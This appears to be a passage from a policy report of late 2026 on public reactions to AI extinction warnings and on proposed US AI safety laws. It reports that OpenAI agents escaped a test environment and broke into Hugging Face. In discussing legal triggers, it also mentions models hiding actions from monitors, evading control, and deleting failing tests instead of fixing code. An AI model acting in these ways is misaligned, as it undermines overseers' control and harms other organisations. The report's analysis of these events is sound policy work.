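Another risk is that people stay in control of AI and use it against one another. A government well ahead in AI-assisted hacking might threaten another country's power grid or banks without firing a shot. Amodei used this argument in 2023, when he told the Senate that pausing American development would hand power to "adversaries who do not share our values". His September 2026 plan for a slower pace still put coordination among democracies first. So a person can take the Chinese threat seriously and still want a slower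 pace, though the threat does rule out a long halt that binds only America.

A lead also helps safety, because only a country that is ahead can spend time on testing without falling behind. This is a better argument for lengthening the lead than for abandoning the tests, and the obvious way to lengthen it is to restrict China's access to chips. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened its controls to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres in other countries, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. That same week Trump suggested that Nvidia might be able to sell its Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. Such a sale would be a normal concession in a trade rivalry, but it is harder to reconcile with a race whose winner takes everything, because China could use large numbers of older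 chips to narrow the lead that Trump says America must keep.

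## What catastrophe messages do to opinion and to action

People who warn of extinction by AI, like those who warn of defeat by China, want to change what the public thinks and what it does, but a warning can change one without the other. Someone can believe that AI might kill everyone and still worry more about the rent. Someone else can want strict rules without believing in extinction, and many people who believe in the danger and want rules will never write to a senator. It helps to ask separately whether people believe a warning, where they rank the danger among their other worries, whether they support regulation, and whether they act.

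### The distraction argument

Critics of the 2023 extinction statement said that such talk draws attention away from present harms. A Nature editorial that year urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", a position that *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes. The critics reason that attention is limited, so a committee that spends time on superintelligence has less time for biased hiring software or deepfakes.

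In *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?*, Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) restate the argument that fear of a single, all-powerful "AI" distracts people from the damage that particular systems do and paralyses efforts to deal with it. They call the public mood a moral panic, a sociologist's term for an outcry far out of proportion to the harm behind it. Their case is conceptual, and they don't measure where attention goes. They also describe opposition to data centres as one of the most bipartisan issues of the 2026 midterms, so voters were fighting over water and electricity in the same autumn that extinction filled the headlines. Those campaigns are hard to reconcile with the claim of paralysis, though biased software may still have been neglected.

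*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) goes through each premise of the argument that talk of extinction distracts people from AI's present harms. One premise is that such talk increases hype and investment in AI. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT caused the investment, which then made people worry about where AI was heading. Even if the talk did bring in money, people would not necessarily neglect present harms. The paper does grant that executives who resist regulation while promising to regulate themselves could draw attention away from those harms.

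Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the argument in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain between February and June 2024. One group read five headlines, each with a few lines of text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read about AI's present harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in subject but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

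The extinction headlines modestly raised ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. Ratings of present harms also rose in the first study, by 0.18 points, though they should have fallen if extinction crowded out other concerns.

One result in the second study did point towards distraction. People who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance after the researchers corrected for the number of tests, and it did not recur in the larger third study. They needed the correction because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and at a 5 percent threshold three or four of those would look significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect.

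The paper's title is therefore a little stronger than its results. Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent evidence of distraction, but this does not show that none occurs. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said more carefully that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems".

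The experiments also tested only part of what the critics fear. A participant could rate every danger highly, whereas a committee has limited time and a foundation has limited money. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly treats the result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but not as an answer about funding, expertise or the attention of regulators. To answer that, someone would have to count hearings, grants and enforcement actions on present harms before and after a burst of news about extinction risk.

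### Why extinction comes last in message tests

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested how compelling 1,063 Americans found 18 messages about AI on 20 and 21 October 2025. Three messages covered each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, mental health, inequality and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly drawn messages and asked which was the most compelling and which the least, so each person saw each message about three times.

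Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Existential risk came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme for most demographic groups. It did slightly better among people aged 18 to 24, coming fourth.

This method forces people to choose, which is useful because many would call everything important on an ordinary rating scale. But the method cannot show whether a message works. Every question produces one "most compelling" and one "least compelling" message, so some must score poorly even if all 18 are persuasive. For example, if 10 people in 100 would sign a petition unprompted, 30 would sign after reading a message about jobs, and 20 would sign after reading one about extinction, the extinction message would rank below the jobs message despite doubling the number of signatures. Trippenbach and colleagues had no comparison group that read no messages,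 and they did not observe anyone signing or writing anything, so their conclusion that extinction messages "fail to mobilize" people goes beyond their data.

Three messages are also a small sample of what could be said on a theme. A single line about an AI therapist who "made me doubt what's even real anymore" lowered the result for the whole mental health category, and one or two badly written lines could have done the same for extinction.

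The four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, which are campaigning or policy organisations. They openly want to mobilise the public. They also think extinction is a real danger, so the result did not come from sceptics with an interest in finding it. They advise winning people over by talking about jobs and children, and using the resulting pressure to get rules that also reduce the larger risks.

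The paper offers three psychological explanations for why the extinction message did poorly. People avoid reminders of death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they find it hard to care about things that have no connection with their own lives. The test did not examine any of these. The third is the most convincing because it fits the paper's data on internet searches. Interest in "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the pause letter and the extinction statement of 2023, and rose only in August 2025, when the press reported on teenagers who had died by suicide after talking to chatbots.

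Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, came closer to measuring action. In its randomised study of March 2026, 3,467 British adults read about harms from AI, and the group then measured their willingness to act. Environmental damage scored 100 on the group's index, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14, the lowest score. The scores are relative, so 14 doesn't mean that 14 percent of readers would act. More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end. Signatures are better evidence than stated intentions, but this total covers the whole study, so it doesn't show which message produced them.

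Like Trippenbach's team, the lab was working for campaigners. In its funding proposal on Manifund, a platform for charitable projects, it promised evidence that AI safety campaigners could "use immediately", and acknowledged that messages that succeed in an experiment may not work outside it. Messages about jobs came first in America but did only fairly well in Britain. Extinction came last in both studies, and because their methods differed, that result is less likely to be an accident of wording.

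### What happens when people read about catastrophe

A study with a control group gives a more favourable picture. For an Oxford master's dissertation, *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk*, Johanna Roniger randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to four groups. Three groups read an article explaining that future AI could cause a catastrophe through misuse or by getting out of control. One version focused on the danger, one on promising ways to reduce it, and one moved from fear to hope. The fourth group was the control.

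The articles had different effects on different outcomes:

| Outcome | What happened |
|---|---|
| Belief in the risk | The frightening article raised it most. The share calling the risk "extremely high" was 9 percent, against 2 percent in the control group |
| Support for a federal AI regulator | All three articles raised it. The hopeful one did best, but the differences between the three could be chance |
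| Support for a six-month pause | The frightening article raised it most |
| Intention to read or talk about the subject | The frightening and hopeful articles both raised it slightly |

Messages about catastrophe can increase support for regulation, even though they lose to messages about jobs when the two compete. Roniger's analysis suggests that people were more willing to back a regulator when they thought regulation would work, which would explain why hopeful messages did at least as well as fearful ones. Roniger also noted, in a reply to readers, that Republicans saw a higher risk than other participants did but supported regulation less.

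The study used only one article of each kind, so some other feature of the hopeful article, such as its greater credibility, may explain the result. Participants answered right after reading, and they reported what they intended to do, not what they later did. Roniger warned that she had "tested too many things without robust hypotheses".

A concrete story may help people take an abstract danger seriously. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports an experiment with 1,794 people, in which stories about single victims raised concern more than statistics did. The most compelling story, about the victim of a nerve agent that AI had designed, was the only invented one. The others came from news reports. Vivid stories evidently persuade people whether or not the events happened, so they are useful to campaigners but unreliable for judging a risk.

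Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports how focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women responded to messages about AI. In July 2026, warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei were fairly convincing to the liberals but not to the conservatives. For the August groups, the research firm replaced these warnings with an account of a real event, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Few participants had heard of the break-in, many were horrified, and talk of catastrophe no longer came across as scaremongering.

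The effect of the Hugging Face story is uncertain because the groups were small, the August participants were different people, and the firm had also changed other parts of the script. In July, participants supported all six proposed regulations, including a "kill switch" and compulsory incident reporting, whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe. Conservatives liked these specific measures better than the general idea of "more regulation".

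### An audience that chose to come

Most experiments give people a few paragraphs to read, but *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* studied an hour-long event. About 180 people attended it at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argued that superintelligence would kill everyone. Greg Kestin, a physics teacher at the university, then raised objections. Soares and Kestin also wrote the paper, so Soares helped to assess his own talk.

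Of the people present, 89 answered the same questions before and after. Their mean estimate of the probability of extinction or a similar disaster rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent, though most gave the same estimate both times. Nine of the 15 people who had known little about the subject raised their estimate, and none lowered it. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered theirs, and none raised it.

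The survey compares the same people's answers before and after the talk, so it is reasonable evidence that opinions in that room shifted, even though the audience arrived unusually worried. It is much weaker evidence about everyone else, because a newcomer who gives up an evening to hear about extinction is probably more open to the idea than one who stays at home. The survey also had no comparison group, and nobody checked whether the change lasted a month. People answered just after the talk, when they knew what the speaker would want to hear.

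The survey is even weaker evidence about priorities. Before the talk, 93 percent of respondents already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, which left little room for an increase. They could agree without saying what should matter less, and the survey had no question about what they would do.

### From concern to action

More than 59,440 people in 63 countries took part in a test of climate messages, according to an account on Resilience, a website about environmental problems. Doom and gloom was the best message for getting people to share information on social media, but it did badly at getting them to take action. If AI warnings work the same way, the enormous audience for Jacob Coxon's resignation post in September 2026 shows that people pass warnings on, but it is weak evidence that they will do anything else.

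Some people do act on a fear of extinction. On its website, *Fighting to keep humanity in control*, ControlAI, a group that campaigns mainly about this danger, counts 140,000 signatures on its statement, 50,000 messages to lawmakers and more than 150 million views of its content. That is fewer than one signature for every thousand views, although one person can account for many views. The campaign could still succeed at that rate, because pressure groups depend on a committed few, while message tests measure the average person. A legislator who receives several hundred letters on a subject is likely to notice.

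Marches have been small. Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!* covered a protest in London in early 2026 that drew about 300 people at its peak and 500 over the day, by one organiser's count. The previous summer's protest drew a few dozen. Warnings about extinction can't alone explain the growth, because the organisers deliberately brought together people worried about safety, jobs, art and democracy.

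### What changed after September 2026

Nearly all of these experiments predate Coxon's post of 8 September 2026 and the alarm that followed. To measure the effect of that alarm, a pollster would ideally have asked the same question in August and again in late September, but the published polls mostly come from different firms that asked different questions.

For the United States, SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports a YouGov survey of 1,770 adults for Yahoo News in October 2025. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) covers 1,007 likely voters in June 2026. Two more polls came after the alarm. A Politico poll surveyed 2,064 adults from 13 to 15 September, and The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) breaks down its results by party. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) was released on 30 September.

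ITPro's *British public deeply fearful of AI* and King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026) describe British surveys from the spring and June. LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings* reports an Opinium survey from late September.

| Outcome | Before 8 September 2026 | After |
|---|---|---|
| Belief, US | 53% think it somewhat or very likely that AI will destroy humanity | 63% see at least a moderate risk of this; 73% are concerned about a threat to human survival |
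| Support for rules, US | 78% prefer mandatory safety standards to no regulation | 86% support independent safety standards |
| Support for rules, UK | About two-thirds want close regulation of AI companies, even if it slows development | 69% want more regulation, 6% want less |
| Own behaviour, UK | 42% deliberately limit their use of AI | Almost 25% say warnings led them to use AI less or stop |

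The ten-point difference between 53 and 63 percent may reflect the polls' wording, because it is easier to agree that there is a "moderate risk" of something than that it is "somewhat likely". In the September poll, 37 percent chose one of the two stronger answers, that the risk was significant or that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. Depending on which answers one counts as belief in extinction, that belief could have risen, fallen or stayed the same.

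YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* covers a longer period. In 2023, 42 percent of liberals and 45 percent of conservatives were concerned that AI would end the human race. By 2026 the figure had risen to 61 percent for liberals and was almost unchanged for conservatives, at 44 percent. But AI became far more capable during those three years, and Trump took up the industry's cause, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of one month.

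Politico found a smaller divide. According to The Blaze's figures, 72 percent of respondents on the left and 61 percent on the right saw at least a moderate risk, and 17 percent on each side thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. The gap was slightly wider on a pause, which 58 percent on the left and 44 percent on the right favoured.

Support for rules was already so high in June that it could hardly have risen much by September. The level of support also depends on the options a poll offers. When the AI Policy Institute asked likely voters to choose between no regulation and a temporary ban on more powerful AI, they chose the ban by 63 to 17 percent. When the alternative to a ban was mandatory safety standards, support for the ban fell to 21 percent. These respondents came from panels that people volunteer to join, which may not be fully representative, but the choice of options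 would affect the results of any poll. A claim that most Americans want to stop AI is therefore hard to judge without knowing what options they were given.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) suggests that the public accepts parts of both emergencies, the danger from AI and the race with China. In a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September, most people worried that AI would harm humans on its own, and a larger majority worried that people would use it to harm others. Most also thought that the United States must develop AI faster than China. Very few wanted to stop AI altogether, and the most common preference was to slow down. Some people want both a slower pace and a lead over China, but most politicians have yet to explain how the country could have both.

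The Opinium figure on behaviour is the most striking of the September results, and a third of 18- to 34-year-olds said the same. But the June survey had found far more people already limiting their use of AI, largely because of privacy and security. Some of them may have named the warnings in September because they were in the news. Records of how much the same people used chatbots in August and October would show whether the warnings changed their behaviour more reliably than their own explanations do.

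One pollster, the Associated Press, did repeat a question. It found that about two-thirds of Democrats were extremely or very concerned about AI's effect on the environment, up from about half in 2025, according to Common Dreams. The clearest measured rise was in concern about a present harm, which is some further evidence against the distraction argument. The available polls can't show that the alarm in September changed belief in extinction or support for rules, though they don't rule out a moderate effect.

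### Broad support and low priority

In July 2023, 70 percent of American voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, according to a poll cited in the Harvard paper. In June 2025, the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries, and respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. The two results are compatible because people in the first poll could call AI risk a priority without giving up another one.

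People can believe AI is dangerous without worrying about it much from day to day. *Effective AI Outreach* cites a 2023 survey in which 22 percent of American adults thought it at least moderately likely that AI would cause extinction within 50 years, while 72 percent worried little or not at all about AI in everyday life. These answers may be inconsistent, but they may also reflect how people cope with a danger that is distant and seems beyond their influence. In Yahoo's poll, most respondents thought AI was likely to destroy humanity, yet 85 percent of the chatbot users found chatbots at least somewhat helpful.

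Extinction is also only one of many reasons people want rules. Social Europe's *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* (2026) describes a survey in 11 countries from the spring of 2024. In every country, a majority wanted an independent authority to oversee generative AI, from around 60 percent in Italy and South Korea to over 80 percent in Britain. Demand for strict rules on AI at work fell sharply when the question described new jobs as well as job losses. A politician who reads such majorities as a mandate to prevent extinction is including many people who want rules because they are thinking about their pay.

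The difference between support and priority matters in Congress because politicians care about votes that might change. For example, 80 percent of voters might support a bill and 10 percent oppose it. If 2 percent of the supporters and 20 percent of the opponents would switch their vote over it, those groups make up 1.6 percent and 2 percent of the electorate, so a senator who backs the bill loses votes on balance. Trippenbach and colleagues cite research consistent with this, which finds that elites and institutions largely determine policy on subjects the public ranks low.

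AI's rank has probably risen since the 2025 survey. LabourList's *The political stakes of AI are rising, and Labour needs answers fast* (2026) reported that AI had gained more ground with American voters over the previous year than any other issue, though an issue can rise quickly and still be far from the top. In the AI Policy Institute's June survey, 74 percent expected AI to become a more important political issue. Most of the September polls covered AI alone, so they cannot show whether it had overtaken the cost of living.

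### Violence that people blame on the rhetoric

A few people may have gone beyond petitions to violence. In April 2026 the authorities charged a 20-year-old Texan with throwing an incendiary device at Sam Altman's home. He then allegedly went to OpenAI's headquarters and struck the glass doors with a chair. Gizmodo's *The AI Doomers Who Are Playing With Fire* reports that police said he was carrying an anti-AI document that suggested he was concerned about existential threats. The Wall Street Journal found that he had called for "Luigi'ing some tech CEOs", a reference to Luigi Mangione, the man accused of murdering the head of the insurer UnitedHealthcare. If these reports are right, hostility to AI was part of the motive.

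Much less is known about an incident two days later, in which two people supposedly fired a gun near Altman's home. The initial suspects were soon out of jail, and Gizmodo gives no motive. LabourList nevertheless cited "two attacks" on Altman as a sign that campaigning against AI could turn violent.

Other cases involve property. Luccioni and LaCroix mention activists who threw acid-filled balloons at a data centre under construction in Amsterdam, and vandals who wrote "BURN THE DATA CENTERS" on the walls of Mila, an AI research institute in Montréal. People oppose data centres for many reasons, so the slogan alone is not evidence that the vandals feared extinction.

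Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, linked the firebomb attack to the public debate about AI, telling the San Francisco Standard that some of the conversation was "not necessarily responsible" and that such ideas "do have consequences". Gizmodo's writer instead blamed AI executives, who had spent years telling the public that their products might end the world. In 2015 Altman said that AI would "probably, most likely, sort of lead to the end of the world". Neither Lehane nor the Gizmodo writer has shown that such statements caused the attack.

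To show that catastrophe messages influenced the attacker, investigators would need to know what he read and when, and whether he came to believe that AI threatened extinction before he decided on violence. They would also have to consider other influences. His reported remark about Mangione suggests he was imitating an attack unrelated to AI, and if he was looking for an executive to hate, he could have found one in another industry. Showing that such rhetoric leads to violence in general would also require comparisons, such as whether attacks become more common after bursts of alarming news, or whether AI executives are attacked more often than equally famous executives in other industries. With so few cases, even a real effect would be hard to detect. The experiments on catastrophe messages don't answer this question, because they measured responses to petitions and policies, not approval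 of violence.

The September alarm cannot have caused an attack in April, though earlier warnings might have contributed to it. If they did, people would have reason to choose their words carefully and condemn violence plainly, but the warnings could still be true, since a frightened person can react just as badly to a true warning as to a false one. Trump's September posts told "Treasonists" and "Traitors" to beware, and someone might take that as permission to attack an AI researcher. Blaming Trump for such an attack would require evidence about what the attacker had read, believed and planned, just as blaming the warnings for the April attack would.

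## What the emergency framing does to legislation

Alarm about AI creates legal obligations for companies only if Congress passes a law or the president uses a power that Congress has already granted. By early December 2026, members of Congress had made about ten proposals on the safety of advanced AI, and Congress had passed none of them. The Commerce Department took the most forceful federal action against an AI model that year, using an existing power that did not require an emergency.

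### What a national emergency is in American law

Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, the president can declare a national emergency. The declaration gives him only powers that Congress has already written into more than a hundred other provisions of law, and he must name the ones he is using. An emergency lapses after a year unless he renews it. Congress can pass a resolution to end it sooner, but he can veto the resolution, so in practice ending an emergency against his will takes two-thirds of both chambers.

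A senator cannot declare a national emergency, so Sanders's speech of 2 December had no legal force. Even a declaration by Trump might not give him power over the danger Sanders described. The emergency law that presidents use most, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, covers threats that come largely from abroad and lets the president block transactions in which foreigners have an interest. It applies more readily to a Chinese company renting American chips than to an American model escaping from a laboratory in San Francisco. Presidents also cannot claim new powers just because a matter is urgent. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that Harry Truman had no authority to seize the steel mills during the Korean War.

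The government can sometimes act without declaring an emergency. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to temporarily block access to new Anthropic models, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Anthropic had to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reported. Officials could therefore already stop a model, but they used a power meant to prevent foreign access to technology, and no AI law defined how dangerous a model had to be before they could stop it.

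Trump's other responses were also executive actions. In June he ordered agencies to design a process for reviewing frontier models (the most advanced ones) before release. A White House official said the agencies had finished by the 1 August deadline, but the government had still not published the result by 6 August, according to a commentary on Representative Ted Lieu's website, *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026). On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, the Washington Examiner reported. A task force like this can coordinate what agencies already do, but it cannot impose duties on companies beyond those in statute.

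The Constitution also lets the president call Congress back "on extraordinary occasions", but nobody with the power to hurry Congress did so. The Los Angeles Times reported that Hillary Clinton wanted an AI commission at "warp speed", a reference to the programme that produced Covid vaccines. The Hindustan Times reported that Speaker Mike Johnson dismissed the idea of "some sort of emergency session", saying America would lose the race to China. By mid-October Congress was out of session until after the elections.

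### Who proposed what

Press accounts often mix up the bills. The Los Angeles Times wrote that the FRONTIER Act, from Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, would put government auditors inside AI laboratories and install a federal "kill switch". The bill would instead have companies hire government-licensed private evaluators. It would let the Commerce Department suspend a model, but the AI Kill Switch Act is a separate bill, from Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, has a third version in which companies would control the switch, according to Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*.

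There is similar confusion about whether the ban on superintelligence has been introduced. Common Dreams reported in *Warning AI 'Could Mean the Demise of Humanity,' El-Sayed Backs Development Pause* that Sen. Sanders and Greg Casar had introduced it in September. But the 3 September announcement from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, called the legislation "forthcoming" and came with a summary instead of a bill.

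| Proposal | Scope | Trigger | Government powers | Status, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders, Casar) | Superintelligence; "advanced" AI during the pause | None; ban and pause apply at once | Destroy banned systems, dissolve companies, up to 20 years in prison | Announced 3 September |
| AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu, Moran) | Systems that cost over $100 million in computing, from companies earning at least $500 million from them | A "covered incident", such as loss of control or 10 deaths | Homeland Security can order limits or a shutdown; fines up to $20 million a day | Introduced in the House, 23 July |
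| FRONTIER Act (Obernolte, Trahan) | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | "Imminent catastrophic risk" | Commerce can suspend a model for 45 or 90 days; fines up to $10 million a day | Introduced in the House, 23 July; Trahan is revising it |
| Senate talks (John Thune, Ted Cruz, Amy Klobuchar) | AI developers | Under negotiation | Commerce could demand proof of reasonable precautions | Talks stalled in September |
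| Anthropic's draft | Frontier models | "Imminent" risk above a set threshold | Commerce can ask a court to block a model | Leaked 16 October; Anthropic promised revisions |

The House bills will expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, unless Congress passes them first. Sponsors of any that expire will have to reintroduce them in the next Congress.

### A ban with a very wide definition

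The summary of the Sanders–Casar bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence more broadly than the title suggests. The definition includes any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. AI that only matches people would therefore count, although it isn't superintelligent in the usual sense. Axios noted that on the day of the bill's announcement, OpenAI released Astra, a model that the company's president said might qualify as artificial general intelligence. If Astra did qualify, the ban might cover a product that people were already using.

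The summary also covers AI capable of planning and carrying out "the disempowerment of humanity", including by overthrowing the government, which is closer to what Sanders fears. But the summary gives no test for that ability, and nobody could safely run a realistic one.

The pause would last until a new cabinet-level agency was running and had set clear rules for reviewing models, so officials would decide when it ended. An administration could prolong the pause by writing the rules slowly, or end it sooner by quickly writing weak ones. A final bill may settle these matters, since a two-page summary always leaves things out. But because violators could face up to 20 years in prison, developers would need to know exactly what they may not build.

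Other members responded to the summer's escapes without emergency measures. On the day Sanders and Casar made their announcement, Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act, under which a federal standards agency would publish voluntary guidelines for using AI agents, according to Common Dreams. *The AI Research and Threat Assessment Act*, from Rep. Sherman's office, describes a plan for research grants and a programme to monitor AI for goals of its own. Neither would stop a dangerous model, but both would help with recognising one, a problem the ban leaves open.

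### What the kill switch would respond to

Lieu argues that Congress should write the procedure in advance because "emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure". Without one, officials would have to choose between doing nothing and "a shutdown felt around the world". This argument treats urgency as a reason to prepare carefully, and parts of the bill reflect that. Officials must first consider milder steps, such as slowing a system down, disabling one ability or moving its users to an earlier version. They must also consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure.

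The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would allow the Secretary of Homeland Security to act after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. The sponsors describe a power over systems that could cause catastrophic harm, but the bill doesn't require a finding that a catastrophe is likely or imminent. One kind of covered incident is unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or does $100 million of damage. Other kinds involve no harm, such as a system hiding an action from the people monitoring it.

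Loss of control is the loosest trigger. The bill defines it as a system pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Taken literally, that includes a programming agent that deletes a failing test instead of fixing the program, a common nuisance for developers. The secretary's order would have to be "proportionate" to the incident, which makes a national shutdown over a deleted test unlikely, but that limit depends on one official's judgment of what is proportionate.

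The secretary would have 90 days to write the shutdown rules and update the definitions of which companies and systems they cover, though federal agencies often need a year or more for a major rule. A company could ask the secretary to reconsider an order and then go to a federal appeals court. The order would stay in force while the secretary considered the request, and the bill sets no date on which it expires.

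### What "imminent" means in the FRONTIER Act

FRONTIER puts tighter limits on the emergency power. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, the Secretary of Commerce could issue a 45-day provisional order based on a preliminary finding. A final order would require a written finding and would expire after 90 days unless the secretary made a new finding. The company could demand a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. By comparison, a presidential emergency lasts a year before it needs renewal.

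The weak point is the condition for using the power. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), also in the U.S. House of Representatives, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with certain weapons, an AI committing a cyberattack or serious crime without real human oversight, or a model evading control. Such a risk is *imminent* if it is "present or impending".

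A model that can help a novice make a pathogen poses a risk today, even if nobody tries to make one for ten years. If a court counts that risk as "imminent," the word adds almost nothing to the emergency provision, and the secretary could suspend any model with a dangerous enough ability. The court might instead require signs that an attack was coming, but then the secretary might not be able to suspend the model in time.

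For everyday oversight the bill uses a different test. The largest developers would hire an evaluator to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of the size and probability of both. In the simplest case, with benefits *B*, a possible loss *L* and a probability of disaster *p*, the model passes if

*B* > *p* × *L*.

A model expected to bring $50 billion in benefits, with some chance of a $1 trillion disaster, would pass if that chance were below 5 percent. The principle is sensible, but evaluators would need a defensible estimate of that probability, and experts' estimates of extreme risks differ enormously. The bill leaves the methods to the evaluators and to a new Under Secretary of Commerce, who would have 180 days to write the rules for licensing evaluators.

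### Who decides, and how fast

Anthropic's draft uses nearly the same threshold as FRONTIER but reverses the procedure, so the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge before blocking a model. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, points out that the judge would decide "without deference" to the department or to independent evaluators, and would have to weigh the harm of blocking the model. Nathan Calvin of the campaign group Encode objects that the draft does not tell the judge to weigh the harm of leaving the model running.

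Under FRONTIER, the company can argue its case only after the government stops the model, but under Anthropic's draft the argument comes first, so the model would keep running unless a judge moved quickly. Hearing the argument first is normal when the government wants to close a business, and it protects companies from careless or vindictive officials. But it is poorly suited to the threat that Anthropic's own chief executive described in September, a swarm of agents that could spread across the internet.

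Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that the draft would also forbid every other federal agency to suspend a model. Critics treated this as a sign of weakness, but FRONTIER has a similar clause, which makes its own procedure the only way for a federal official to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Clearer differences are that Anthropic's draft would let evaluators certify themselves and would never allow the department to set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than FRONTIER. Hashim thinks it improves on FRONTIER in places, including its rules on company security and on AI that automates AI research.

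The Republican leader, Thune, and his colleagues discussed a "duty of care" in the Senate talks. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) described a power for the commerce secretary to request proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. "Reasonable" is vague, but courts have long applied it to doctors and drivers, and the standard can become stricter without a new vote in Congress as knowledge improves. Officials also don't have to prove that disaster is near to apply it.

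### What California and New York did instead

States were already passing AI laws before the alarm of 2026. In September 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53, which requires the largest AI companies to publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents within 15 days, with penalties of up to $1 million. New York followed three months later with faster reporting and larger fines. Illinois has since passed a law that adds independent audits. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that such laws share a core requirement that companies write and publish safety plans.

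A company breaks these laws by failing to publish or report, which a court can establish from documents without proof that a catastrophe is coming. The drawback is that the laws let a state learn about a dangerous model but do not give it the power to switch the model off.

California's law did not even require a report on the summer's best-known incident, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The law counts a loss of control only if it kills or injures someone, and nobody was hurt. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to evade controls, but exempts behaviour during an evaluation designed to provoke it, and the agents had escaped during such an evaluation, as the Hindustan Times explained. The exemption makes sense for a test that stays in the laboratory, since companies should be free to look for bad behaviour without reporting each instance. Its drafters apparently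 did not foresee a test that would damage another company.

The Kill Switch Act might leave the same gap, because its covered incidents must occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", though lawyers could argue that agents loose on the internet are no longer in a test. The draft is dated 13 July, so its drafters probably wrote the exemption before they knew of the escape. FRONTIER would do better because it lists "loss of control" as a reportable incident, with no exemption for testing and no requirement of injury. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, this covers any model that breaks out of its test environment. However, the bill does not define "loss of control", so a company could dispute that interpretation.

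Reporting deadlines also don't help with the time before anyone notices an incident, and neither does a kill switch. According to Sen. Sanders's office, OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach. The Kill Switch Act would give a company 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it, so the government might hear about a similar escape a month after it began. Moran's separate AI Incident Reporting Act would cut the 15 days to seven.

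### Whether alarm opens a window for law

The political scientist John Kingdon argued in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) that a "policy window" opens when a recognised problem, a workable proposal and a favourable political mood coincide. These windows are usually short. Campaigners who think September 2026 was such a window want Congress to act before attention moves on.

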